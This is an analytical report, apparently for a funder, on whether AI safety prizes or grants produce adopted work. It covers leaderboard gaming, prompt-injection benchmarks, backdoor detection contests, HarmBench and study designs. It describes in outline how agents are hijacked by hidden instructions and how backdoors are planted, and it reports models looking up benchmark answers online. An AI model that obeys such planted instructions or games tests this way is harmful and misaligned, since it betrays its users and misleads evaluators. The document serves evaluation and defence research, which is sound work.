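The best-documented dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models on general chat ability, not safety. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two replies from anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

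To see how much luck this could involve, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that can hide its lower scores benefits from this error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

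The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one part of the paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as people voted on the released model. It also said that any company could test privately under a policy LMArena had published in March 2024. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since LMArena ran the ranking and many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models in it.

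New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not the score of a version designed to please Arena's visitors. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 model in the ranking was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking separately.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Under Arena's milder policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions and see the results privately, but Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

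Selective reporting is even easier when companies can run a safety benchmark themselves, because nobody else sees the results they discard. A contest organiser has more control over what is reported. Our foundation, for example, could publish a score for every final entry.

### Safety rankings in company publicity

There are few documented cases of AI companies advertising their place in a safety ranking, and the clearest come from Anthropic. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the company said the model was harder to fool with prompt injection (hidden malicious instructions) than any other leading model, based on a benchmark by Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming contests. The model ranked first but was still easy for a persistent attacker to fool. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the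 first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic published another Gray Swan ranking for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the best model from another company. Despite this large lead, an agent that read 10,000 pages containing such attacks would obey about 20 of them at the reported single-attempt rate of 0.2%.

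These claims are about a specific weakness, and the scores don't seem to rise automatically as models improve, so they aren't safetywashing in the sense of passing off capability as safety. For example, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as the 20.8% against the older GPT-5.5. A reader could still mistake the result for a general verdict on safety, especially as Anthropic presented the Opus 4.5 ranking under the heading "A step forward on safety". Anthropic has also provided prize money for Gray Swan's contest, which is a reason to want other organisations to test the same weakness, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

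AI companies do not seem to have advertised a contest result as proof that a model is safe overall. The closest case is a company's internal rule that used a single benchmark to make a broad judgement. In August 2025, xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, published a risk management framework. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, the framework's misalignment standard for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark. The post's objection was that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) refers only to "a set of benchmarks" for the risk of losing control of a model. This avoids relying on one narrow test but gives outsiders less to check.

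Independent organisations can make broad claims too. The Center for AI Safety publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests, including MASK, MACHIAVELLI and a test of overconfidence. In *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the center called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model. The index measures something besides capability, because Gemini 3 Pro came first on the center's capability rankings and ninth on risk. But an average can hide a serious weakness. A model with a risk score of 10 on five tests and 90 on the sixth averages about 23, so it looks safer than a model that scores 30 on all six, even though the second model is the better choice for someone worried about the sixth danger.

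Some rankings make it easier to see how far the best company is from being safe. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices as well as ranking them. Anthropic came first in its July 2026 index with only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking based on how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A customer can learn more from a dollar cost than from a rank, because the cost would show if even the top entry was cheap to break.

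### Whether grants avoid the problem

A benchmark can end up on a public leaderboard whether a grant or a prize paid for it, because anyone can rank models with a published test. Scale AI's *MASK* page, for example, belongs to a set of public safety leaderboards that also includes PropensityBench. People reading these rankings have no reason to consider how the researchers were paid.

Grants also give researchers a reason to exaggerate. Ren and colleagues name grant applications and public relations as sources of safetywashing, because researchers can attract funders by describing work on general capability as safety work. Grant reviewers and prize judges can both question that description.

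Critics of benchmarks can still support contests, as the Center for AI Safety does. Its researchers wrote most of *Safetywashing*, and it also ran SafeBench, the contest for better safety benchmarks, which is consistent with the paper because the paper's remedy requires new tests. But the center now helps make benchmarks, rewards other people's and uses them to rank models, so researchers elsewhere should check whether its tests measure what it intends.

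Those checks can be expensive. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on advanced AI chips. They have released their data so that other researchers can test new benchmarks more cheaply. One member of the team acknowledged support from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Our foundation could fund similar work by setting aside part of its $500,000 for a group with no entry in the contest. That group would test whether high scores on the backdoor benchmark reflect better detection or just more capable models.

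## What became of winning entries

Organisers announce who won a contest but rarely report who later used the winning entries. When the entry is a test of AI models, readers can learn some of this from system cards, the reports that companies usually publish on how they tested a new model, and from similar reports by government institutes. Read in order of publication, these show when a winning test came into use and when people stopped relying on it.

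### Forty hacking puzzles

SafeBench opened in March 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It attracted nearly 100 entries, and in April 2025 the judges gave $50,000 each to three new safety benchmarks and $20,000 each to five others. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score.

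Cybench, one of the $50,000 winners, has the best-documented history. Its 40 puzzles come from hacking competitions, where players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) rated each puzzle by how long the fastest human team had needed, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best AI model tested solved seven of the 40. Without hints, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

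According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company ran its first cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, testing Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench. Cybench scores also appear in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

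| Date of report | Model | Tester | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Zhang and colleagues | 17.5% |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 43% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 | NIST | 73.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 79% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 93% |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | xAI | 53% |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because the testers set up their models differently and Anthropic left out three of the puzzles, but these differences are far too small to explain the rise. Given 30 attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every puzzle Anthropic ran, and Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart. Zhang and colleagues had intended Cybench to stay relevant for years, but it stopped being useful for comparing the leading models 18 months after publication and less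 than ten months after the prize.

Another weakness of public puzzles is that people post the solutions. When NIST examined records of its own Cybench tests, it found three cases of GPT-5 looking up an answer online and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so.

Testers have since moved to harder benchmarks. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists five tests of hacking ability, none of which is Cybench. NIST used one of the five, ExploitBench, to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several other organisations were building new tests of this kind.

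A test that the leading models have outgrown can still show that another model is behind them. In April 2026 xAI used Cybench to argue that Grok 4.20 did not exceed the existing frontier and so did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks. The argument is reasonable, but a company whose model led the field could not have used it.

### Hidden instructions

AgentDojo, another $50,000 winner, tests how well AI agents resist prompt injection, for example when a bill they have to pay contains an instruction to send money to a thief. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 tasks and 629 security test cases.

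The US AI Safety Institute used and extended AgentDojo in January 2025. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, its staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding attacks, such as tricking an agent into running an unknown program or sending all of a user's files to a stranger. They also worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks aimed at Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo. The staff then published their improved version.

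This is the most useful kind of adoption, because outsiders both used the benchmark and repaired it. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which CAISI worked with Gray Swan to collect more new attacks.

AgentDojo has also produced at least one unflattering result. In August 2025 xAI reported that attacks on Grok 4 succeeded 2% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 5% and 1% for the two versions released that November, but the figure for Grok 4.20 in April 2026 was 33%. xAI's card doesn't explain the increase, and says only that safety training greatly improved the model's resistance to attack. The testing conditions may have changed, since the Grok 4 test included a protective warning in the model's instructions. Customers who compared the cards could still see the increase and ask xAI about it.

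Researchers were still using AgentDojo two years after its publication. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it as the main test for 13 models from six providers.

### The other six winners

Two of the $20,000 winners also reached AI companies. BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find mistakes in instructions for biology experiments. Grok 4 scored 47%, compared with 38% for human experts. xAI cited this result and a virology test as evidence that the model had superhuman skill in these areas. It added filters to block help with biological weapons because of the model's strong biological abilities. This is a rare case in which a winning benchmark seems to have contributed to a specific safeguard. For Grok 4.20, xAI used other biology tests and no longer reported BioLP-bench.

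*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can exploit 40 serious flaws found in real web applications. It has outlasted Cybench in at least one company's reports. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a score of 39.8%, so the test can still measure improvement. NIST has also published scores on a benchmark called CVE-Bench, probably the same one.

The third $50,000 winner, BackdoorLLM, is the closest to our foundation's problem. It compares ways of planting backdoors in language models, so that researchers can develop defences. Its creators presented it at NeurIPS in 2025, according to their slides, *Backdoors on LLMs*. It doesn't appear in xAI's cards for Grok 4 or Grok 4.20, plausibly because it requires someone to plant backdoors in models first, whereas a company can run Cybench on a finished model and report one number. This makes BackdoorLLM more useful to a researcher developing a detector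 than to a company describing a product.

The remaining three winners do not appear in the same cards. They test resistance to jailbreaks that use images, methods for detecting models that fake good behaviour, and models' knowledge of their own situation. Academic researchers may use them heavily even if no company does.

### How much credit the prize deserves

AgentDojo came out in June 2024, ten months before it won. By then its creators had presented it at a major conference, and it had "since sparked a lot of interest", according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). The US institute finished its work on AgentDojo before SafeBench closed to entries. The prize can't have caused that use, and it can't explain much of the later use by people who had already heard of the benchmark.

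SafeBench accepted benchmarks published after the contest opened, even if their creators had started work earlier, so it partly worked as a retrospective prize. JailBreakV, the benchmark of image-based jailbreaks, appeared within two weeks of the opening, which was too little time to build its 28,000 test cases. Other teams may have started because of the prize or worked harder to win it, but the organisers don't seem to have asked them.

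Cybench also had grant funding, for which Zhang and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,937,000, almost 60 times the size of the prize, for a Stanford team under Percy Liang, one of Cybench's creators, to develop a benchmark of AI agents' hacking skills. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024, a month before the Cybench paper. The notice doesn't name Cybench, and a grant that large was probably meant to cover later work too. Still, anyone comparing what contests and grants have achieved would have to count Cybench for both.

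In Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, Andy Zhang, who led the project, said the team had wanted from the first day to make something others would adopt. People who already have that aim may not need a prize if they have a grant.

SafeBench could still have helped by drawing attention to the winners. xAI used three of the eight winning benchmarks in its Grok 4 model card, published four months after the awards. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, so the company could have learned about them without the contest.

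### Tasks that larger models got wrong

In 2022, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues offered up to $250,000 through the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Larger models are usually better at almost everything. Such a task might reveal a flaw that would grow as companies built bigger models. The judges awarded none of the large prizes but gave $5,000 each to 11 tasks, or $55,000 in all.

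One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was a good decision. Suppose a woman accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and she wins. Accepting was a bad decision, because the bet loses $89.50 on average. The larger models in the contest were more likely than the smaller ones to approve of it because it had turned out well. Another winner, Memo Trap, asked models to finish a famous saying with a word other than the usual one. Larger models had memorised more sayings and were worse at changing the endings.

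Many of these trends soon reversed. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing as those in the contest. Performance still fell as models got larger on only four tasks, while on six it fell at first and then rose. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got every Hindsight Neglect question right.

Researchers therefore did use the tasks, but mostly to show that a problem had gone away. This was useful to learn, because a safety researcher extrapolating from the original results would have predicted the opposite. It also suggests the judges were right to withhold the $100,000 top prize, which they had reserved for stronger evidence of a serious and lasting flaw.

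### Looking for triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023 were the contests most similar to our foundation's backdoor contest. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues ran both at NeurIPS. In the first, entrants had to work out which of a large set of neural networks contained backdoors. In the second, entrants had to find triggers that the organisers had planted in a language model, and were told what the model would write in response to them.

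The 2023 results should worry anyone planning a similar contest, because entrants rarely found the triggers the organisers had planted. Narek Maloyan and colleagues, who took part, reported that leading teams could nearly always find some text that produced the required output. But the best methods scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers, roughly what an entrant could get by guessing sentences of a similar style. Apparently, many texts can make a language model produce a given output, and most have nothing to do with the backdoor.

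No AI company appears to have said that it uses a winning detector from either contest. Some may use one privately, but they have little reason to, given the weak results on planted triggers.

The 2023 contest had more influence through its second half, in which entrants wrote programs to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In February 2024 Mazeika and several other organisers published HarmBench, which contains 510 kinds of harmful request and a standard way of judging whether a model has complied. They used it to compare 18 methods of attack on 33 models and defences. Other research groups reused some of the requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. In January 2025 Cisco used an automated attack to try 50 HarmBench prompts on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and reported that all of them worked.

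HarmBench wasn't a winning entry, and its creators might have made it without holding a contest. But to run one, they had to decide what counted as a successful attack and apply that rule to strangers' work, which is good practice for building a benchmark. A funder that looked only at what became of the winners would miss this benefit.

### Paying teams to put their tools to use

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, planned for adoption from the start of its AI Cyber Challenge. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* describes a competition for autonomous systems that find and repair security flaws in well-known open-source software. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws already in the software.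 The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

The finalists had to release their systems for anyone to use. DARPA and a partner agency then offered another $1.4 million to teams that got their technology working in software that hospitals, power companies and other essential services rely on. This resembles the refrigerator prize that depended on sales, but this money was in addition to the main prize, so a team that built a good system could still win something if nobody adopted it.

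Finding the 18 real flaws was immediately useful, because the software's maintainers could fix them whether or not they adopted a team's system. It is less certain that the systems themselves will stay in use. The teams built them around the language models of 2025, and general-purpose models have since become much better at finding flaws unaided, so a maintainer may now find it easier to use a new model than to install a specialised system. Unless the teams keep updating their systems, part of the $1.4 million could go towards connecting tools that are already out of date.

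### A winning system Netflix didn't use

The Netflix Prize shows the risk of paying for the last few points of accuracy. The winners reached the 10% target and collected their $1 million in 2009. In 2012 the Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained that the company had tried some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Customers had also begun streaming films instead of waiting for discs in the post, so predicting star ratings mattered less.

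Netflix got more from an earlier stage. In 2007 it paid a $50,000 progress prize to a team that had combined 107 methods to improve accuracy by 8.43%. Netflix's engineers picked out the two best methods, which together gave an improvement of about 7.5%, nearly 90% of the full gain. These two were simple enough to use, and the engineers put them into service after adapting them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million.

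Our foundation could apply this lesson by offering a separate prize for the best detector that runs on one ordinary computer, or by rewarding the simplest entry that scores within a point or two of the winner. Otherwise, the leading entry will tend to be a large mixture of methods, because adding another method takes a team little effort and may raise its score.

### A race that trained an industry

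By contrast, DARPA's driving contests had a modest first result but great influence later. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. The best one got stuck after about seven miles, and nobody won. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won $2 million. Carnegie Mellon University won a third contest, on mock city streets, in 2007.

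Google hired Thrun and Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, for a project it began in 2009. That project became Waymo, which sells rides in driverless taxis. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which makes driverless lorries. Another entrant, David Hall, who ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne, developed a spinning laser sensor after competing. Most of the vehicles that completed the 2007 course carried the sensor.

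Few people still use the winning vehicles' software, so a count of adopted entries would miss nearly all of this. The contests also failed by the standard their sponsor cared about most. Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, and the army fell far short of that.

Grants and contracts deserve part of the credit. Carnegie Mellon had worked on self-driving vehicles with government money since the 1980s, and in 1995 one of its cars steered itself for most of a journey across the United States. DARPA also paid 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance for the 2007 contest. The races seem to have brought these researchers together, shown investors that the technology could work, and made it easy for Google to see whom to hire. AI safety contests might do the same, but their organisers would have to keep track of the people as well as the entries.

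### The missing record for grants

No AI safety funder seems to have published a comparable account of which methods its grants paid for and who uses them now. The closest is a 2021 review by the researcher Nuño Sempere of 23 grants that the Long Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019, not all of them for AI safety. He judged 11 at least as successful as expected and six less successful, and found too little information about the other six. A grant can also meet its funder's expectations without producing anything that a developer uses.

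This gap is hard to fill from outside. The call for proposals that funded the Stanford team also led to grants of $2,077,350 to New York University, $1,721,079 to the University of Maryland and $800,000 to the University of Illinois Foundation for benchmarks of AI agents' hacking skills. With the Stanford grant, these come to about $7.5 million, or 30 times SafeBench's prize money. Daniel Kang, who led the Illinois project, is one of the creators of CVE-Bench, so this call may have helped pay for two of SafeBench's eight winners. But Open Philanthropy's notices describe what the researchers planned, and an outsider can't tell from them what the New York and Maryland grants produced.

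The results of direct research are easier to trace, because companies and institutes put their names on what they release. xAI ran Cybench with Inspect, a free testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, and the US institute adapted AgentDojo to work with Inspect. xAI also based its tool for auditing Grok 4.20 on Anthropic's Petri. Of the nine outside tests in the Grok 4 card, three won SafeBench prizes, and the other six came from AI companies, nonprofit organisations and a government institute without help from that contest.

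The most widely adopted method to come out of safety research also came from direct research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained the AI to do what people preferred. This became a standard way of teaching chatbots to follow instructions. Open Philanthropy had agreed that spring to give OpenAI $30 million over three years, but the work would very probably have happened without the grant.

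### What people take up

In these few contests, outsiders have adopted tests much more visibly than defences. Companies or governments have used at least four of SafeBench's eight winners, and OpenAI used a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize. Researchers soon broke the winning image defences from NIPS 2017, and the winning trojan detectors have no known users. The AI Cyber Challenge, the only one of these contests that paid for adoption of its entries, may turn out to be an exception.

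There are good reasons to expect such a difference. A company can run a benchmark on a finished model in a day or two and stop using it the next year. A defence has to work inside the product, where it may slow the model down or block legitimate requests, and somebody has to maintain it. Christiano's training method spread despite such drawbacks because it made chatbots more useful to customers. Companies would have to adopt a backdoor detector for its safety benefits alone.

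However, part of the difference may come from what companies choose to publish. They name the tests they run because a familiar benchmark makes a system card more convincing, but they have good reason to hide the details of their defences from attackers. Several companies could be using a winning detector without outsiders knowing. There are also few cases. Even if developers used half of all winning defences, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of three was used.

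Adopted tests also become outdated quickly. Cybench and AgentDojo are both publicly available, and both gave governments and companies a useful test to run within a few months. But leading developers needed a replacement for Cybench before the prize was a year old. A funder that wants a benchmark to stay useful should probably hold back part of the money to pay for harder questions.

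## What evidence on adoption would settle the question

Companies or governments have used at least half of SafeBench's winners, but a funder deciding whether to hold another contest would also need to know how many of those benchmarks would have been used without the prize, and what $250,000 in grants would have produced instead. Data could settle the dispute by showing whether a contest or a grant more often leads to work that other people use, when a funder spends the same amount on the same kind of problem. A full answer would also cover whether the result changes with the type of problem, and whether the adopted work works as intended.

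### Four grades of adoption

Installing a backdoor detector is a much stronger form of adoption than mentioning it in a paper, so a study should record the strongest form that each piece of work reaches.

| Grade | What it would mean for a backdoor detector | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Other researchers mention it | Citation databases |
| Research reuse | Other researchers run it or build on its code | Papers and public code |
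| Testing | A company or government institute runs it on a model that is in use or about to be | System cards and government reports |
| Protection | A company uses it to train or guard such a model | Mostly by asking the company |

Citations are easy to count but show only that other researchers know about the work. They may cite a detector just to report that it failed. Citation counts also favour researchers with famous employers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for research on safety and reliability than the leading universities. A funder that relied on citations might conclude that direct research beats both contests and grants, even though part of the difference may come from the companies' fame.

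Reuse in research is better evidence, because it shows that someone outside the original team got the method to work. When a developer tests its model on a benchmark, that shows someone responsible for a real model thought the result worth having. These tests are also fairly easy to count. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a database of benchmark results from 35 developers, which a researcher could search for every benchmark that a prize or grant had paid for. But a missing result is weak evidence that a developer didn't use a benchmark, because *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that safety-critical categories of information often appeared in fewer than half of the 100 model cards it sampled.

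Protection matters most, since it is the only grade that changes how a model behaves or what an attacker can do with it, but it is also the hardest to observe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the questions and the list of companies also changed. Companies usually published some evaluations but were especially secretive about training data. Counting adoption from public documents will therefore overstate the results of whichever funding scheme pays for more benchmarks.

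Some companies may benefit from a method without knowing it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers often train downloadable models partly on the output of other models, and rarely disclose how this affected safety. If one company uses a prize-winning training method and a second company trains its model on output from the first company's model, the second model may inherit some of the benefit.

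### Why the existing record can't answer the question

Developers might have used a winning entry even if it had not won a prize. Cybench, for example, was already in use when the Center for AI Safety gave it an award. Grants have the same problem, because a strong applicant rejected by one funder may get money from another.

Funders also use contests and grants for different kinds of problems. Suppose developers adopt 25% of detectors and 5% of theories, however the researchers were paid. If contest projects are 80% detectors and 20% theories, and grant projects are the reverse, developers will adopt 21% of contest projects and 9% of grant projects. Contests would look more than twice as good even though the method of payment made no difference.

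Adoption can also take years. *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) found an average gap of about seven years between an academic finding and the first product or process that depended on it. AI companies can move much faster, as they did with Cybench, but a theory of corrigibility may well need that long, so a study that stopped after two years would favour benchmarks. Researchers could check every project at two years and again at seven, counting from the day the funder announced the money, because counting from publication would ignore the time it took to do the work.

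Developers also keep some of their methods private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that the company doesn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that it does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, since French-Owen was describing a lot of practical work on problems such as hate speech and prompt injection. The post also speculates that a company might hide a safety technique that was too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it.

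### Entries on either side of the prize line

One way to estimate what would have happened without a prize is to compare entries that barely won with entries that barely lost, as Howell and colleagues did with firms that applied to the US Air Force. If developers adopt more of the winners' work, the prize probably caused the difference.

In *Reducing information frictions in venture capital*, Howell (2020) studied 87 competitions in which new companies pitched to judges. Winning a round raised a company's chance of getting outside financing by about 35%. The effect was greatest for companies that ranked just above the cutoff for winning but received no cash, which suggests that investors were responding to the recognition. A similar result in AI safety would be a reason to give more awards, with less money for each.

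This comparison measures the effect of winning, which can differ greatly from the effect of holding the contest. Suppose the contest prompts two teams to build detectors they would not otherwise have built, and each detector has a 20% chance of adoption. The winner is no more likely to be adopted than the loser, so the comparison shows no effect, even though both detectors exist because of the contest. The comparison can also overstate the contest's effect. If publicity leads a company to choose the winner over an equally good runner-up, the winner's gain is the runner-up's loss, and the world has no more working detectors than before.

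Losing can also change what people do next. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed young scientists whose applications for large grants from the National Institutes of Health fell just above or below the funding line. A narrow rejection led to about a 13% chance that a scientist would permanently disappear from the agency's records of applicants and grant holders. But over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues concluded that the departure of weaker scientists could explain only part of this gap.

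A study that followed only the people who stayed in AI safety could therefore make grants look harmful, so it should follow everyone who applied. Early success can also bring more funding. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes another competition in which applicants who narrowly won later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because many of the losers stopped competing. If a developer adopts a winner's method five years later, the later grants may explain much of that success.

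Organisers of AI safety competitions could make this comparison now if they have kept their judges' rankings. SafeBench, for example, could compare its eight winners with the next eight entries. This would take little work, but it would not be conclusive. Even if four of the winners had been adopted and none of the runners-up, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 8% of the time.

### Drawing lots for grants

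A lottery gives a cleaner comparison, because chance alone decides who gets the money. It also need not waste much money on bad research. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an analysis of National Institutes of Health grants in which reviewers could identify the best 2% of proposals, but their scores barely predicted success among the rest of the top 20%. When one grant later did well and another didn't, the scores identified the successful one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

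In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council began choosing some grants by lot from a shortlist made by reviewers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, compared the winners and losers among 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers, with a margin of error from 0.67 to 1.39. The grants might have cut output by a third or raised it by more than a third, so the trial provides very little evidence about whether they worked.

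A much larger draw, in a business-plan competition run by the Nigerian government, gave clear results. A computer picked 729 winners from 1,841 semi-finalists, and each received about $50,000 (McKenzie and Okunogbe, 2023, *Long-term impacts of winning a Business Plan Competition*). *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) surveyed the applicants over five years and found that winning raised the chance of having a firm with at least ten workers by more than 20 percentage points. Despite its name, the competition paid people in advance on the strength of their plans, so it is evidence about grants.

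Most research funders that draw lots use them on too few applications for anyone to learn much. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots only to break ties at the funding line. Its *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* reports that this affected 9 of 278 proposals in one round. At that rate, collecting 400 cases would take about 44 rounds.

Other funders use wider draws. In one programme of the Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder, a panel rejects the weaker proposals, awards half of the money to the strongest, and distributes the rest by lottery, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. The British Academy puts every application that meets its quality standard into the draw, about 60% of the total. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number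 of applicants rose by about 70% after the change. Because the pool of applicants can change this much, a funder should compare winners and losers from the same draw rather than current grantees with those from before the lottery. The Academy extended its trial to 2028 because three years had been too short to see what the research led to.

The Alignment Project could have used the Volkswagen method by funding the best 20 of its 101 shortlisted proposals outright and drawing another 40 by lot from the remaining 81. This would have left 41 good proposals for comparison. Drawing lots might also save reviewers' time. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* describes a German funder that draws lots first and sends only the selected applications to reviewers, which costs an estimated 68% less than ordinary review.

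A lottery among applicants shows what a grant achieves compared with no grant, but not what a contest would have achieved with the same money.

### Assigning matched problems at random

To compare contests and grants directly, a funder could list problems, sort them into similar pairs and toss a coin to decide which problem in each pair goes to a contest and which to a grant. One pair might be finding backdoors in models that write software and finding them in models that summarise documents. The coin toss prevents the funder from giving the easily scored problems to contests.

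The contest and the grant in each pair must cost the same in total. If building the hidden models and checking entries costs $150,000, a $500,000 contest has $350,000 left for prizes. The grant's budget must also cover its reviewers. The study should report the unpaid work of losing teams and rejected applicants separately.

No funder seems to have tried this. The nearest precedent is the Air Force programme that Howell and colleagues studied, but its open and specific competitions both paid in advance, and nobody assigned topics at random. Adoption was also easier to measure there than in AI safety, where nobody keeps a record when an AI company downloads a free detector. The government keeps records of its contracts, and according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the researchers counted a technology as adopted if the firm won another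 military contract worth more than $50,000 within 24 months.

The results would apply only to problems that suit both schemes, so a question too vague to announce as a contest can't go on the list. The funder could include some theoretical questions by using judged prizes, but that would test judged prizes rather than scored contests. Grantees might also read what contestants publish, which would make the two schemes look more alike than they are.

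### How many projects it would take

Suppose developers adopt 10% of the projects under one scheme and 20% under the other. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of projects in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

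The study would need about 200 projects in each group. The AI Alignment Prize, the Alignment Research Center's prizes, the AI Alignment Awards, the AI Worldviews Contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench made only 81 main awards in total, and many of those were for essays rather than software a company could install. Gray Swan paid 161 people in one contest, but it paid them to break AI agents, not to build something a developer could adopt.

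The Alignment Project's lottery would have supplied about 40 projects in each group. A study of that size would detect the difference only about one time in four. It could reliably detect a gap as large as 10% versus 35%, but few funders would expect one that large.

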